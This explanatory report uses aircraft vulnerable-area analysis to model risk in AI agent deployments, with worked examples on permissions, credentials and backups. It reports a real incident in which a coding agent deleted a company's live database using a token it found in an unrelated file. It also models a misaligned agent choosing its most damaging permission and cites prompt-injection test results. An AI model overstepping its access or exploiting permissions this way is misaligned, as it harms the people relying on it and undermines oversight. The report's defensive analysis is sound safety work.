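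Another likely cause is correlation between phases, which the paper says its cyber model neglects. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of seven phases 95% of the time, and the other half pass each phase 45% of the time. The average is 70% per phase, and an expert who thinks about phases one at a time might well give that figure for each, which implies that 0.7⁷, or 8%, of attacks succeed. But the skilled half complete the attack 70% of the time and the others almost never, so the true rate is 35%. After the first few phases, nearly all the remaining attackers are skilled, so the conditional probabilities should rise. Anterola and colleagues deal with this in the section on biological risks by estimating each level of attacker separately, but they do not do so in the cyber estimates.

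Success on the range also rises steadily with the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), with no levelling off in tests up to 100 million tokens. An agent with a large token budget can presumably retry a phase. If a phase succeeds 65% of the time and the agent gets three independent tries, it gets through 96% of the time. Newer models also do better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed none of fifteen attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completed two of ten. A single set of phase estimates cannot match all of these models.

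Anterola and colleagues leave the question open because they regard the borrowed phase values as placeholders until experts have estimated the phases of a network takeover. They can wait because either value leaves their total harm far above the $1 billion they use for comparison. Their totals use the 0.60. Replacing it with 0.084 would cut the harm from the two affected types of attack from $18 billion a year to about $2.5 billion, and the total from about $68 billion to $52 billion. The payroll company might not be able to wait, since a sevenfold error in a miss rate could easily decide whether it lets the agent work overnight.

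The company could avoid such a gap by taking both figures from the same tests. If it records how far each simulated attack gets, as in the table of a hundred aircraft, it can calculate every conditional probability from the counts, and their product will equal the end-to-end rate. The end-to-end rate is the better estimate of the total risk, at least for the conditions tested, while the conditional probabilities are more useful for finding the weakest layer.

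### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into events and estimates their probabilities. Its use for AI is still at an early stage. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a sound assessment needs both a scenario that leads step by step from a hazard to a harm and an estimate of how likely and how severe each step is. They find that most published work on AI does only one of these, and that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. Companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate. Demand for better risk models is growing, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks.

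Several established tools fit the agent's chain. An event tree starts from a first event and branches at each layer, according to whether that layer works. The four-event chain is the path through the tree where every layer fails. A fault tree starts from the loss and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both can represent alternative routes to a loss, which a single chain cannot. If an agent has two independent routes to the payroll data, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. An analyst who listed only one route would estimate 30%. Anterola and colleagues want a later version of their model to use an attack tree, which would represent cases where one attack makes another possible.

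Other tools represent dependence directly. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on those linked to it, so "the model is misaligned" could affect both the probability of an attempt and the probability of getting past the monitor. A copula is a function that combines the probability distributions of separate variables and specifies how strongly the variables depend on each other.

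A model can treat each step's probability as uncertain and still treat the steps as independent. In one example, Adams and colleagues replace the fixed probabilities in their six-step chain with uncertain ones that average about 0.91. They draw each step's probability separately, and the chain succeeds 56% of the time. Using a single draw for all six steps, which might be appropriate if they all depend on one underlying skill, would raise the figure to 62.5%. Both versions use the same estimates for each step, so the analyst needs data on how the steps succeed and fail together to tell which version is right.

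Touzet and colleagues do not expect probabilities to be enough. All five industries they compare (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. They think such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because developers train the models instead of specifying them by hand and cannot fully explain how they work. Some layers around a model are easier to guarantee. If the payroll agent's machine has no physical connection to the bank, the company can assign zero probability to a direct transfer from that machine. It would still have to estimate the chance that the agent's code moves the money later, after someone installs the code on a connected machine.

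## How do engineers calculate an aircraft's vulnerable area?

The earlier examples assumed that half of all hits bring an aircraft down. To estimate this fraction, P(K|H), engineers work out what a fragment would strike at each point where it could enter the aircraft, and how likely the damage is to cause the defined loss. They express the result as a vulnerable area, which they can compare between designs or divide by the aircraft's presented area to get P(K|H).

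Novak worked through the method by hand for the A-20 Eliminator, a twin-engined, single-seat attack aircraft that he had designed for a course. Because the aircraft existed only on paper, nothing about it was classified. He chose its component probabilities himself, so his results illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real aircraft.

### Critical components and the kill tree

The analyst first defines the loss, which for Novak was an attrition kill at the five-minute level. Novak then listed the critical components, which are those whose failure, alone or together with others, could cause that loss.

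Analysts can search for critical components by working forward from the failure of a part or backward from the loss of the aircraft. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they work out what would happen if each part failed. They then use a damage mode and effects analysis to determine how a fragment could cause that failure and what else the damage might set off. A fault tree starts with the loss of the aircraft and traces its possible causes. Novak used all three methods, and his list of critical components includes some that the aircraft does not need to fly, such as the motor of a missile under the wing, presumably because it could burn or explode.

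The kill tree shows how the critical components back each other up. Trueblood (1987), in *A Case Study of a Combat Helicopter's Single Hit Vulnerability*, explains that killing the aircraft takes a complete cut through the trunk. Components without backups sit one above another on the trunk, so the failure of any of them cuts it. Where two components can do the same job, the trunk splits into two branches, and the enemy has to cut both. The same information can be written as a logical expression. A much simplified one for Novak's aircraft would be:

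Loss = pilot OR fuel tank fire OR (left engine AND right engine)

The tree depends on what the analyst counts as a loss. If turning back counted as a loss, and pilots turned back whenever an engine failed, each engine would move onto the trunk.

### From a component to an area

Engineers then assign each critical component a probability that it will fail if a fragment hits it, written P(k|h). The lowercase letters refer to one component, and the capitals in P(K|H) refer to the whole aircraft. A component's probability depends on the weight and speed of the fragment. Novak assumed a 100-grain fragment (about 6.5 grams) travelling at 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres) per second. He gave an engine 0.3, a hydraulic pump 0.4 and the pilot 1.0.

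Those values describe a component on its own. Inside the aircraft, other parts slow the fragment before it reaches the component, so Novak reduced the values. One fuel tank has a value of 0.65 by itself, 0.30 when the fragment has already gone through the cockpit, and 0.20 on a more obstructed path. The Air Force called the component values "the heart of any vulnerability analysis" in its plan for assessing the F-22 fighter, which appears in National Academies Press' *Meetings, Site Visits, and Discussions*. Some of the values come from live fire tests, but engineers have to estimate many of the rest using their judgement.

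A component's vulnerable area is its presented area multiplied by its probability of failure if hit:

A(v) = A(p) × P(k|h)

If no critical component has a backup and none lies behind another, the aircraft's vulnerable area A(V) is the sum of the components' areas. Dividing by the presented area of the whole aircraft, A(P), gives the probability that a random hit causes a loss:

P(K|H) = A(V) / A(P)

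*6-DOF simulation and the vulnerable area of the Air-to-Air missile* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses this simple version for a fighter with three critical components. The probabilities below are the paper's assumptions, and the areas are invented for an aircraft with a presented area of 400 square feet.

| Component | Presented area (sq ft) | P(k\|h) | Vulnerable area (sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
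| Cockpit | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Fuel tank | 80 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Engine | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Total | 150 | | 70 |

P(K|H) is 70/400, or 17.5%. A hit on the cockpit is always fatal, but the cockpit contributes least to the total vulnerable area because it is small. An engineer who wanted to reduce the total would probably start with the engine.

A hit anywhere on the tank's 80 square feet has a 30% chance of causing a loss, which gives the same average result as 24 square feet where every hit is fatal. Because those 24 square feet don't correspond to a particular part of the tank, *Vulnerability assessment to projectiles* (Lomazzi, Cadini and colleagues, 2021) describes vulnerable area as an index.

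### Tracing a fragment through the aircraft

In a real aircraft, components lie behind one another, and a single fragment can hit several. Analysts therefore lay a grid over a view of the aircraft from the direction of the threat. They draw a shotline through each cell, a straight line that represents the fragment's path, and list the components in the order it crosses them. Novak used cells of one square foot.

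Lomazzi and colleagues wrote software that also calculates how much each component slows the projectile. They tested it on a simplified attack helicopter with a rifle-calibre armour-piercing bullet. On one path from the front, the bullet passes through the pilot at 830 metres per second, without slowing in the model, and exits the gearbox casing at 808. The near wall of the engine slows it to 372, and the far wall stops it, so any component behind the engine on the same line would be safe from that bullet.

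The cells must be small enough that the shotlines do not miss small parts. Lomazzi and colleagues tried sizes from 5 to 200 millimetres and chose 25. Sizes up to 40 millimetres kept the error within 1% from all three directions they checked. Cells of 70 millimetres also met that limit from the front, but only by chance, because the errors switch between positive and negative as the cells get larger.

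A straight shotline is a simplification, because a fragment can glance off a surface and hit components that the line misses. *New method for calculating aircraft single-hit vulnerability considering threat ricochet* deals with these ricochets.

### Three paths through Novak's aircraft

Novak calculated three shotlines in detail. On the first, the fragment enters through the cockpit. It can kill the pilot (0.9), break a mechanical linkage to the tail (0.2), destroy a fuel tank (0.3) or break a longeron, one of the long beams that stiffen the fuselage (0.1). None of these has a backup, so the aircraft survives only if all four do:

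(1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.050

The probability of a loss is therefore 0.950. Since the cell measures one square foot, its vulnerable area is 0.950 square feet. Adding the four failure probabilities would count a fragment that both kills the pilot and destroys the tank as two losses, giving an impossible probability of 1.5.

The multiplication assumes that components fail independently once the analyst has allowed for the slowing of the fragment. This is only roughly true, because if the first component slows the fragment more than expected, the components behind it are less likely to fail.

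Most of the risk on this path comes from the pilot, who has no armour. If armour cut the pilot's kill probability from 0.9 to 0.45, the probability of a loss would fall to 0.72.

The second path starts in the air inlet of the left engine and crosses seven components. Two of them, a hydraulic line (0.3) and another longeron (0.05), have backups elsewhere in the aircraft. A single fragment on this path cannot destroy both the component and its backup, so Novak leaves them out of the calculation. The inlet (0.4), a fire in the forward fuel tank (0.15), the linkage to the ailerons (0.1), a missile motor (0.5) and a second fuel tank (0.2) remain:

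0.6 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.184

This gives a probability of loss of 0.816, but it ignores cascading damage, in which a component hit by the fragment damages one the fragment missed. A fragment entering a full tank sends a pressure surge through the fuel, an effect called hydraulic ram. On the A-20, this can weaken the forward tank until fuel leaks into the inlet and the left engine ingests it. Novak puts the chance of losing the aircraft this way at 0.25, although the shotline never touches the engine. The probability of survival then falls to 0.184 × 0.75 = 0.138, and the probability of loss rises to 0.862.

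| Probability of loss on the second path | Without the cascade | With the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the backups | 0.816 | 0.862 |
| As if there were no backups | 0.878 | 0.908 |

The thesis makes two errors here. It lists this cell's vulnerable area as 0.979 square feet, but its own formula gives 0.862. It also measures the benefit of removing the cascade by comparing survival of 0.184 with 0.122, the figure with neither the cascade nor the backups. The correct comparison is with 0.138, so removing the cascade improves survival by a third.

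Novak's treatment of the engines is also questionable. On this path, losing the left engine brings the aircraft down, but on his third path both engines have to fail. He may have been thinking of a fire, since he mentions elsewhere that fuel drawn into the engine could start one. If the left engine merely stopped and the other kept the aircraft flying, the cascade would not bring the aircraft down and the answer would be 0.816.

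The third path crosses both engines. The left has a failure probability of 0.25 and the right, which the fragment reaches later and more slowly, 0.15. Either engine can keep the aircraft flying, but one fragment can now destroy both, with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Five other components on the path have no backup: a rudder actuator (0.3), a fuel vent line (0.35), the engine accessories (0.2), a fuel flow line (0.65) and a rudder linkage (0.2). Two longerons have backups off the path and drop out. The chance of survival is:

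(1 − 0.0375) × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.098

The probability of loss is 0.902. If the path had crossed only one engine, it would have been 0.898 (a survival probability of 0.102, which Novak prints as 0.101). The fragment can disable both engines, but this barely changes the total because damage to the other components would usually bring the aircraft down anyway. On a path with fewer exposed parts, the overlap between the engines would increase the probability of loss much more. Protecting the fuel flow line completely would reduce the probability of loss to 0.72.

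### Adding up the grid

The last step is to add the vulnerable areas of all the cells. Novak calculated only three of them and guessed a total of 300 square feet to show how the formula works. With a presented area of 399 square feet, P(K|H) is 300/399, or 0.752. The misprinted 0.979 hardly matters here, since it would add only about 0.12 square feet to a guessed total.

The grid could make a bigger difference. Novak counts 449 cells of one square foot each, more than the aircraft's presented area of 399 square feet, perhaps because cells along the outline are partly empty. Treating every cell as full would raise the presented area to 449 square feet and lower P(K|H) to 0.67 for the same vulnerable area, so an analyst has to measure both areas the same way.

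All of this applies to one direction of attack, from 45 degrees to the side and 45 degrees in elevation, whereas standard assessments cover 26 directions. Lomazzi and colleagues examined 540 combinations of angles for their helicopter and found that P(K|H) ranged from 3.5% to 14.3%. It was highest from the front, where the crew were exposed, and only about 5.5% from directly behind, where armoured seats stopped most of the bullets heading for the crew. Comparing these figures with Novak's 75% is not very informative, because the two studies use different projectiles and Lomazzi and colleagues, whose study was only a demonstration, set the engine's own failure probability to zero.

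Although the numbers were only illustrative, the exercise showed Novak where his design was weak. In a second version he moved the air intakes away from the forward fuel tank, lowered the cockpit to expose less of the pilot, and added shields against flying splinters. The F-22 went through three major rounds of analysis and redesign during its early development before its vulnerability was low enough.

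### Why backups should not share a path

Lomazzi and colleagues tested the value of separation by adding two dummy components to their helicopter, each with a failure probability of 0.5. They calculated the chance that a single hit on the helicopter would end the pair's function, first assuming that both components were necessary and then that either was enough.

| Position, seen from the threat | Both necessary | Either is enough |
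|---|---|---|
| Overlapping only slightly | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| One directly behind the other | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A backup cuts the risk by a factor of about 13 when the two components overlap only slightly, and by a factor of about three when one is directly behind the other. In the second case, a bullet that hits both has a 75% chance of disabling at least one and a 25% chance of disabling both, so a backup removes two thirds of the risk. If the components do not overlap at all, no single bullet can hit both, and a backup removes the whole risk from a single hit.

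Components without backups are better grouped together than spread out, the opposite of components with backups. Suppose an aircraft needs two components, each of which presents 10 square feet and has a 0.5 probability of failing when hit. Side by side, they have a vulnerable area of 10 square feet. One behind the other, they have a vulnerable area of 7.5 square feet, because some bullets that disable the second have already disabled the first.

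Components that appear far apart from one direction can line up from another. Two engines side by side are separate targets for a missile from below, but a fragment from the side could pass through both. Distance also gives limited protection if damage can spread, as it does from the fuel tank to the engine on Novak's second path.

### More than one hit

Single-hit analysis assigns no vulnerable area to a component whose backup lies outside the fragment's path. This underestimates the aircraft's vulnerability if it takes several hits, because one fragment may destroy the left engine and a later one may destroy the right.

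Suppose an aircraft presents 400 square feet. Its components without backups have a vulnerable area of 20 square feet, and so does each of its two engines, which do not overlap. Each random hit then has a 5% chance of destroying something essential, a 5% chance of destroying the left engine and a 5% chance of destroying the right. The chance of surviving n hits is

2 × 0.90ⁿ − 0.85ⁿ

The chance that the essential components and the left engine all survive is 0.90ⁿ, and the chance is the same with the right engine instead. Adding the two double-counts the cases where both engines survive, so the formula subtracts their probability once.

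| Hits | Chance of loss if engines never failed | Chance of loss if either engine is enough | Chance of loss if both engines are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 80% |

After one or two hits, the aircraft with a backup engine is about as likely to survive as one whose engines cannot fail. After ten hits it has lost much of that advantage, because it has often used up the backup.

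In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, the statistician Abraham Wald wrote pᵢ for the probability that the i-th hit downs a plane that has survived all the earlier ones. In the example, p₁ is 5% but p₁₀ is 7.9%, because many of the aircraft still flying after nine hits have only one working engine.

*Damage accumulation and probability of kill for gun and target engagements* (Chircop and Kachoyan, 2018) discusses two common shortcuts, which are to treat each hit as independent or to assume that a kill takes a fixed number of hits. In the example, treating every hit as an independent 5% risk would put the chance of loss after ten hits at 40% instead of 50%. Assuming a fixed number of hits would leave out the chance that the first hit kills the pilot.

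The exact method, a Markov chain, tracks every combination of working and failed components and the chance that the next hit moves the aircraft from one combination to another. This is easy with two engines, but each additional component can double the number of combinations, so twenty components could produce more than a million. *Solving the combinatorial explosion problem when calculating the multiple-hit vulnerability of aircraft* (Pei and Song, 2006) avoids this by simulating many random sequences of hits and counting how often the aircraft is lost.

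*New method for calculating aircraft equivalent single vulnerable area*, by Pei, Song and Han, uses simulation to estimate the average number of hits it takes to kill an aircraft. It then calculates the vulnerable area of an aircraft without backups that would take the same average number of hits to kill. Its example aircraft takes an average of 13.3 hits, which corresponds to a vulnerable area of 30 square feet. A single-hit analysis gives 20 square feet.

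### What COVART automates

The main American program for these calculations is COVART, the Computation of Vulnerable Area Tool. DSIAC's *Vulnerability Toolkit* (2019) describes how it works with other programs. FASTGEN traces the shotlines through a three-dimensional model of the aircraft and lists the components on each line, with their thicknesses, the gaps between them and the angles of impact. Penetration models then estimate how the projectile slows down, and one of them, FATEPEN, can also model a fragment breaking into a cloud of debris and track the pieces. COVART calculates the probability that each component on the path fails, combines the components using fault trees, and totals the vulnerable area for each component, each system and the whole aircraft.

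COVART users still have to supply the aircraft's shape and materials, the list of critical components, the fault trees, a description of the weapon, and the failure probabilities. COVART splits those probabilities into the chance that a hit stops a component from working and the chance that this damage kills the system. It can trace millions of shotlines consistently, but it cannot detect that a user has left out a critical component or given a fuel tank the wrong value. In 1995, *Vulnerability Assessment Tools*, a National Academies Press review of the models behind the F-22, described vulnerability modelling as "at best, an art of estimation" and called for tests of large assemblies to check it.

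### The assumption of random hits

The formula P(K|H) = A(V)/A(P) is correct only if a hit is equally likely to land anywhere on the presented area. This may be a fair approximation for fragments from a warhead that explodes some distance away, but it is a poor one for a missile that homes in on a hot engine.

When hits are not evenly spread, the analyst multiplies each component's failure probability by the share of hits that land on it, then adds the results. In the cockpit, fuel tank and engine example, random hits gave a 17.5% chance of loss. Suppose half of the hits strike the engine and the rest fall at random over the other 340 square feet. The engine contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The cockpit and tank have a combined vulnerable area of 34 square feet, so they contribute 0.5 × 34/340 = 0.05. The chance of loss is now 35%, double the earlier figure, although the aircraft and its vulnerable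 area have not changed.

An enemy who could always hit the engine would succeed 60% of the time, and one who could always hit the cockpit would succeed every time. Few gunners can aim that precisely at a moving aircraft, but a misaligned agent may be able to choose exactly which file or account it attacks.

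## Can a vulnerable area be calculated for an AI deployment?

An analyst could list everything an agent can reach, estimate the chance that misuse of each item would cause the defined loss, and add up the results, much as aircraft engineers do with components. But permissions have no natural size comparable to a component's area, and an agent may choose which one to misuse.

### Translating the method

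| Aircraft | AI deployment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Presented area | All the resources and permissions the agent can reach | No unit of size |
| Critical component | A permission whose misuse could contribute to the defined loss | The agent may need it for its work |
| Component's P(k\|h) | Chance that misuse of the permission leads to the loss | Few tests to draw on |
| Vulnerable area | Sum of those chances, with every permission weighted equally | Changes if someone divides the permissions differently |
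| Shotline | Everything that one credential opens | Nothing slows down along the way |
| Kill tree | Attack tree | The agent may combine permitted actions |
| Random hit | Misuse unrelated to the damage it could do | The agent may choose |

The table is an analogy. No published method seems to cover all of it, but methods exist for some parts. For the presented area, *SoK* (2025), a survey of how AI agents obtain and use authority, describes methods that draw a graph of permissions and count every resource a given user or program can reach. Connections matter more than distance here because, as Bryant points out, a cyber weapon can reach anything connected to it, although it affects only specific systems, unlike a missile, which can damage anything within its limited range.

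The payroll company should count every permission its agent could use, including those it has never used according to the logs. An unused permission is part of the presented area, just as a fuel tank is before it has been hit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, had more privileges than they needed.

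Attack trees can serve as the kill tree, since they show which actions can cause a loss on their own and which only in combination. In his drone example, Bryant gives one branch a probability of zero because the drone flies home if it stops receiving encrypted commands. He leaves the branch in the tree so that testers still consider it. The company could do the same with permissions it believes are harmless.

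### A hundred permissions

Suppose the payroll agent has 100 permissions and the analyst weights them equally. Only five can cause the defined loss if misused, with invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The vulnerable area is the sum of these probabilities, 2.1 permissions. Dividing it by the presented area of 100 permissions gives a P(K|H) of 2.1%, if each permission is equally likely to be misused.

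An agent that wants to cause the loss and knows what its permissions do will pick the first of the five and succeed 80% of the time, which is 38 times the random figure for the same deployment.

| | Vulnerable area | Random misuse | Chosen misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 permissions | 2.1 | 2.1% | 80% |
| Without the most dangerous one | 1.3 | 1.3% | 50% |
| Without the 95 harmless ones | 2.1 | 42% | 80% |

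In the last row, removing harmless permissions raises P(K|H) 20-fold, to 42%, because the same vulnerable area is now spread over only five permissions. This can make the deployment look worse than it is. If a careless agent's attempts to use a missing permission simply fail, like fragments that miss a smaller aircraft, the company is no worse off than before. If the agent tries one of the remaining five instead, the risk really has increased. An analyst comparing designs should therefore consider how often misuse gets through as well as P(K|H).

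The random figure suits accidents and careless behaviour, where the agent's choice of permission has little to do with the damage. For deliberate behaviour, the company needs the worst case the agent can reach. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for much larger disasters. It recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, which stops once the connections that drive it are broken. For an AI that is working to undermine human control, it recommends planned escalation, because the AI will adapt to the response.

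The 80% figure is the worst case for a single attempt. If the agent tries all five dangerous permissions and the outcomes are independent, it causes the loss 96% of the time. Removing the most dangerous permission lowers this only to 82%, so this restriction helps much less against an agent that can keep trying. However, a misaligned agent may not be trying to cause the defined loss. If it is only looking for a forbidden shortcut through its task, the most useful permission may be one of the harmless ones.

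### What counts as one permission

When an aircraft analyst makes the grid finer, each cell gets smaller, so the total vulnerable area hardly changes. Splitting an agent's permissions, however, can increase the total. Suppose an administrator replaces the agent's most dangerous permission, which lets it edit the payroll database, with a separate permission for each of the database's four tables, and misuse of any one of them still causes the loss 80% of the time. The agent can do exactly what it could before, but the vulnerable area rises from 2.1 to 4.5 and the random figure from 2.1% to 4.4%. The worst-case figure stays at 80%, which is another reason to prefer it.

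A single permission can also cover very different actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks for testing agents. The user asks the agent to raise a standing rent payment. The same tool can also redirect a different payment to a stranger's account, so a permission that names only the tool allows both actions.

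Analysts could draw finer boundaries, but they would have to agree on where to put them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a company has to limit an agent's privileges: which tools are shown to it, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and what authority the agent passes to other agents.

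Choosing a level may still not settle which of two sets of permissions is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) uses the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to look for the smallest set that is enough for a given task. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks have more than one such set, and the alternatives always allow different operations. The figure for Google is 3.2%. To choose between the alternatives, someone has to judge which operations would be worse to misuse.

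### Between carelessness and deliberate choice

Careless agents make more errors in some situations than in others. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that they do so more often after a tool has temporarily failed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites results from 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

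This matters because the powerful permissions are usually the dangerous ones. Suppose half of the payroll agent's errors involve its ten most powerful permissions, which include the dangerous five, and the rest involve the other ninety. Even without bad intent, the chance that an error causes the loss is then 0.5 × 2.1/10, or 10.5%, five times the figure for evenly spread errors.

Deliberate misuse depends on what the agent knows. One way to model limited knowledge is to assume that the agent understands the effects of only a random subset of its permissions and misuses the most dangerous one it understands.

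| Permissions the agent understands | Chance of loss | After removing the most dangerous permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 19% | 12% |
| 25 | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | 60% | 41% |
| All | 80% | 50% |

An agent that understands a tenth of its permissions is already nine times as dangerous as one that picks at random. It may also learn more as it works, by reading documentation or watching what its actions do, so an estimate of the danger from its first night could soon be too low.

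If the company is instead unsure whether a misuse is deliberate, it can average the random and worst-case figures, weighted by the chance of each. With a 3% chance that a given misuse is deliberate and fully informed, the result is 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.021, or 4.4%, more than double the random figure. But the weight is a guess about the agent's motives, and a company with little evidence about them would do better to report the two figures separately.

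### One credential, several targets

A credential determines which resources an agent can reach together, just as a fragment's path determines which components it can hit together. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single access token let an AI coding agent delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting some storage, which turned out to hold the live data, using a token it had found in an unrelated file.

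The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's account with its cloud provider, Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own report of the incident, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. The deletion also affected the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the PocketOS founder's statement that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Abdelwahab says only that they looked unavailable to the customer. Railway later recovered the data, so if the defined loss was permanent loss of data, PocketOS narrowly avoided it. If the defined loss was an interruption to customers' business, it happened, because some rental firms could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect their cars.

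The effect of a command depended on its route as well as its target. A customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly deleted the volume immediately. Novak gave a fuel tank different failure probabilities on different paths for a similar reason. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to direct commands and now delays the deletion of backups too.

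The payroll company could make the same mistake with two backups. Suppose either backup can restore the database, and an agent that has deleted the database has a 10% chance of gaining control of any particular administrator account. If each backup has its own account and the two chances are independent, the agent can destroy both backups 1% of the time. If one account controls both, the agent can destroy them 10% of the time, the same as with a single backup. In that case, the second backup still protects against a failed disk but adds no protection against this agent.

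Two backups under one administrator account are like two engines in the path of one fragment, but they are more likely to be lost together. On Novak's third path, the fragment disabled both engines less than 4% of the time, partly because it had slowed down before it reached the second. An agent using the administrator account can delete the second backup as easily as the first. If the account can also read a file of other passwords, the agent can get into whatever those passwords open.

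A diagram of the system would show two backups either way. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends limiting what a single run can access and destroy, and testing recovery by causing failures instead of inferring it from a diagram. The payroll company could usefully test each credential in turn, on a copy of the system, to find everything its holder could delete.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

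The oldest remedy is least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access its job requires. It directly reduces the presented area, but the agent can no longer complete some tasks. Static limits are hard to set because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will take, so newer systems narrow the agent's permissions while it works.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds limits for agents that delegate work to other agents. Each agent in the chain can pass on only part of its own authority, so a compromised agent further down can do no more damage than the agent above it could. Software outside the AI model enforces the limits, so they do not depend on the model's cooperation.

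Muruaga also deals with harmful combinations of permitted actions. The payroll agent's job may include both reading salary records and sending email outside the company, but doing both could leak the records. An analysis of single misuses would give each permission a vulnerable area of zero, much as a single-hit analysis does for an engine whose backup lies off the fragment's path. Two different permissions misused at random would be this pair only once in 4,950 times, but an agent that wanted to leak the records would choose both.

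His system records earlier actions and blocks combinations that someone has listed as forbidden. He tested it by inserting the harmful action directly into the agent's work, so the result would not depend on whether the model resisted manipulation. The success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four AgentDojo settings. Adding a check that each action fitted the declared task cut the success rate of data destruction from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The guarantee covers only the listed combinations, and the system does not check whether a single permitted action is a good idea.

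Information-flow control restricts what the agent can do with data it has already read. Software labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted, and anything the agent derives from the data inherits those labels. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), once an email from an unknown sender has entered the agent's context, the system can refuse any consequential action, such as sending a message to an outside address. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how to keep more actions available by isolating the model that plans the work from untrusted data. The agent's presented area therefore changes during a task, depending on what it has read.

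*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the command line, where a command's effects are hard to predict. Flowsh runs each command in isolation and records which files and websites it reads. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the rules, and it checks network requests before they are sent because they can't be recalled. The user can still approve an effect that the rules forbid. The labels stay with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

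No attack on Flowsh succeeded in 19 test cases where attackers had planted instructions in the agent's data, even when the attackers fully controlled the model's output from that point on. Nineteen cases are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 15%, so the stronger evidence is Flowsh's design, which applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgement. Flowsh also asked for human approval less often than a permissive sandbox that asked the user about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. It needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a set of command-line tasks, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. Users of one coding agent approve about 93% of the requests they see, and users may answer more carefully if they are asked less often.

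Kim and colleagues treat the model as trusted and look for harmful influence in the data it reads. Labels that mark untrusted sources would not reveal a harmful goal the model acquired in training. Labels that specify who may read the data are more useful against such a model, if the company enforces them in every case, because they restrict where data can go regardless of the agent's reasons.

### Attempts to measure reachable harm

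Several researchers have put numbers on what an agent could do, and *Ajar* comes closest to the ratio of vulnerable area to presented area. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, most of which involved an action that the task did not need. They tested whether five security systems would allow each action. An unneeded action has a weight of 1 if it is reversible and only reads or drafts something, 3 if it is reversible but affects someone else, 9 if it is irreversible but affects only the user, and 27 if it is irreversible and affects other people or moves money. A system's leakage is the total weight of the unneeded actions it allows, divided by the total weight of all the unneeded actions tested.

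Leakage is an average, so it can hide the worst case. In a test with one money transfer and 27 harmless reads, a system that allows only the transfer scores 0.5, the same as one that allows only the reads.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also counted how many of AgentDojo's attacks each system left open, meaning it would have allowed every action the attack needed. The results below are for systems that use Claude Sonnet 5 to make or support their decisions, and for two reference rules.

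| System | Leakage | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks only the tool's name | 0.355 | 99 of 609 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 0.301 | 74 of 581 |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | 0.103 | 34 of 609 |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 16 of 609 |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 25 of 609 |
| Rule that checks the exact details of each call | 0.002 | 1 of 609 |

Permission Assistant has the lowest leakage of the five systems, but CaMeL leaves fewer attacks open. With a smaller model, AC4A's leakage falls to 0.090, the same as CaMeL's in the table, but it still leaves 46 attacks open. The leakage figures for the four tighter systems are too close for the tests to rank them reliably. But systems with similar average leakage can differ greatly in how exposed they are to an attacker who picks a target.

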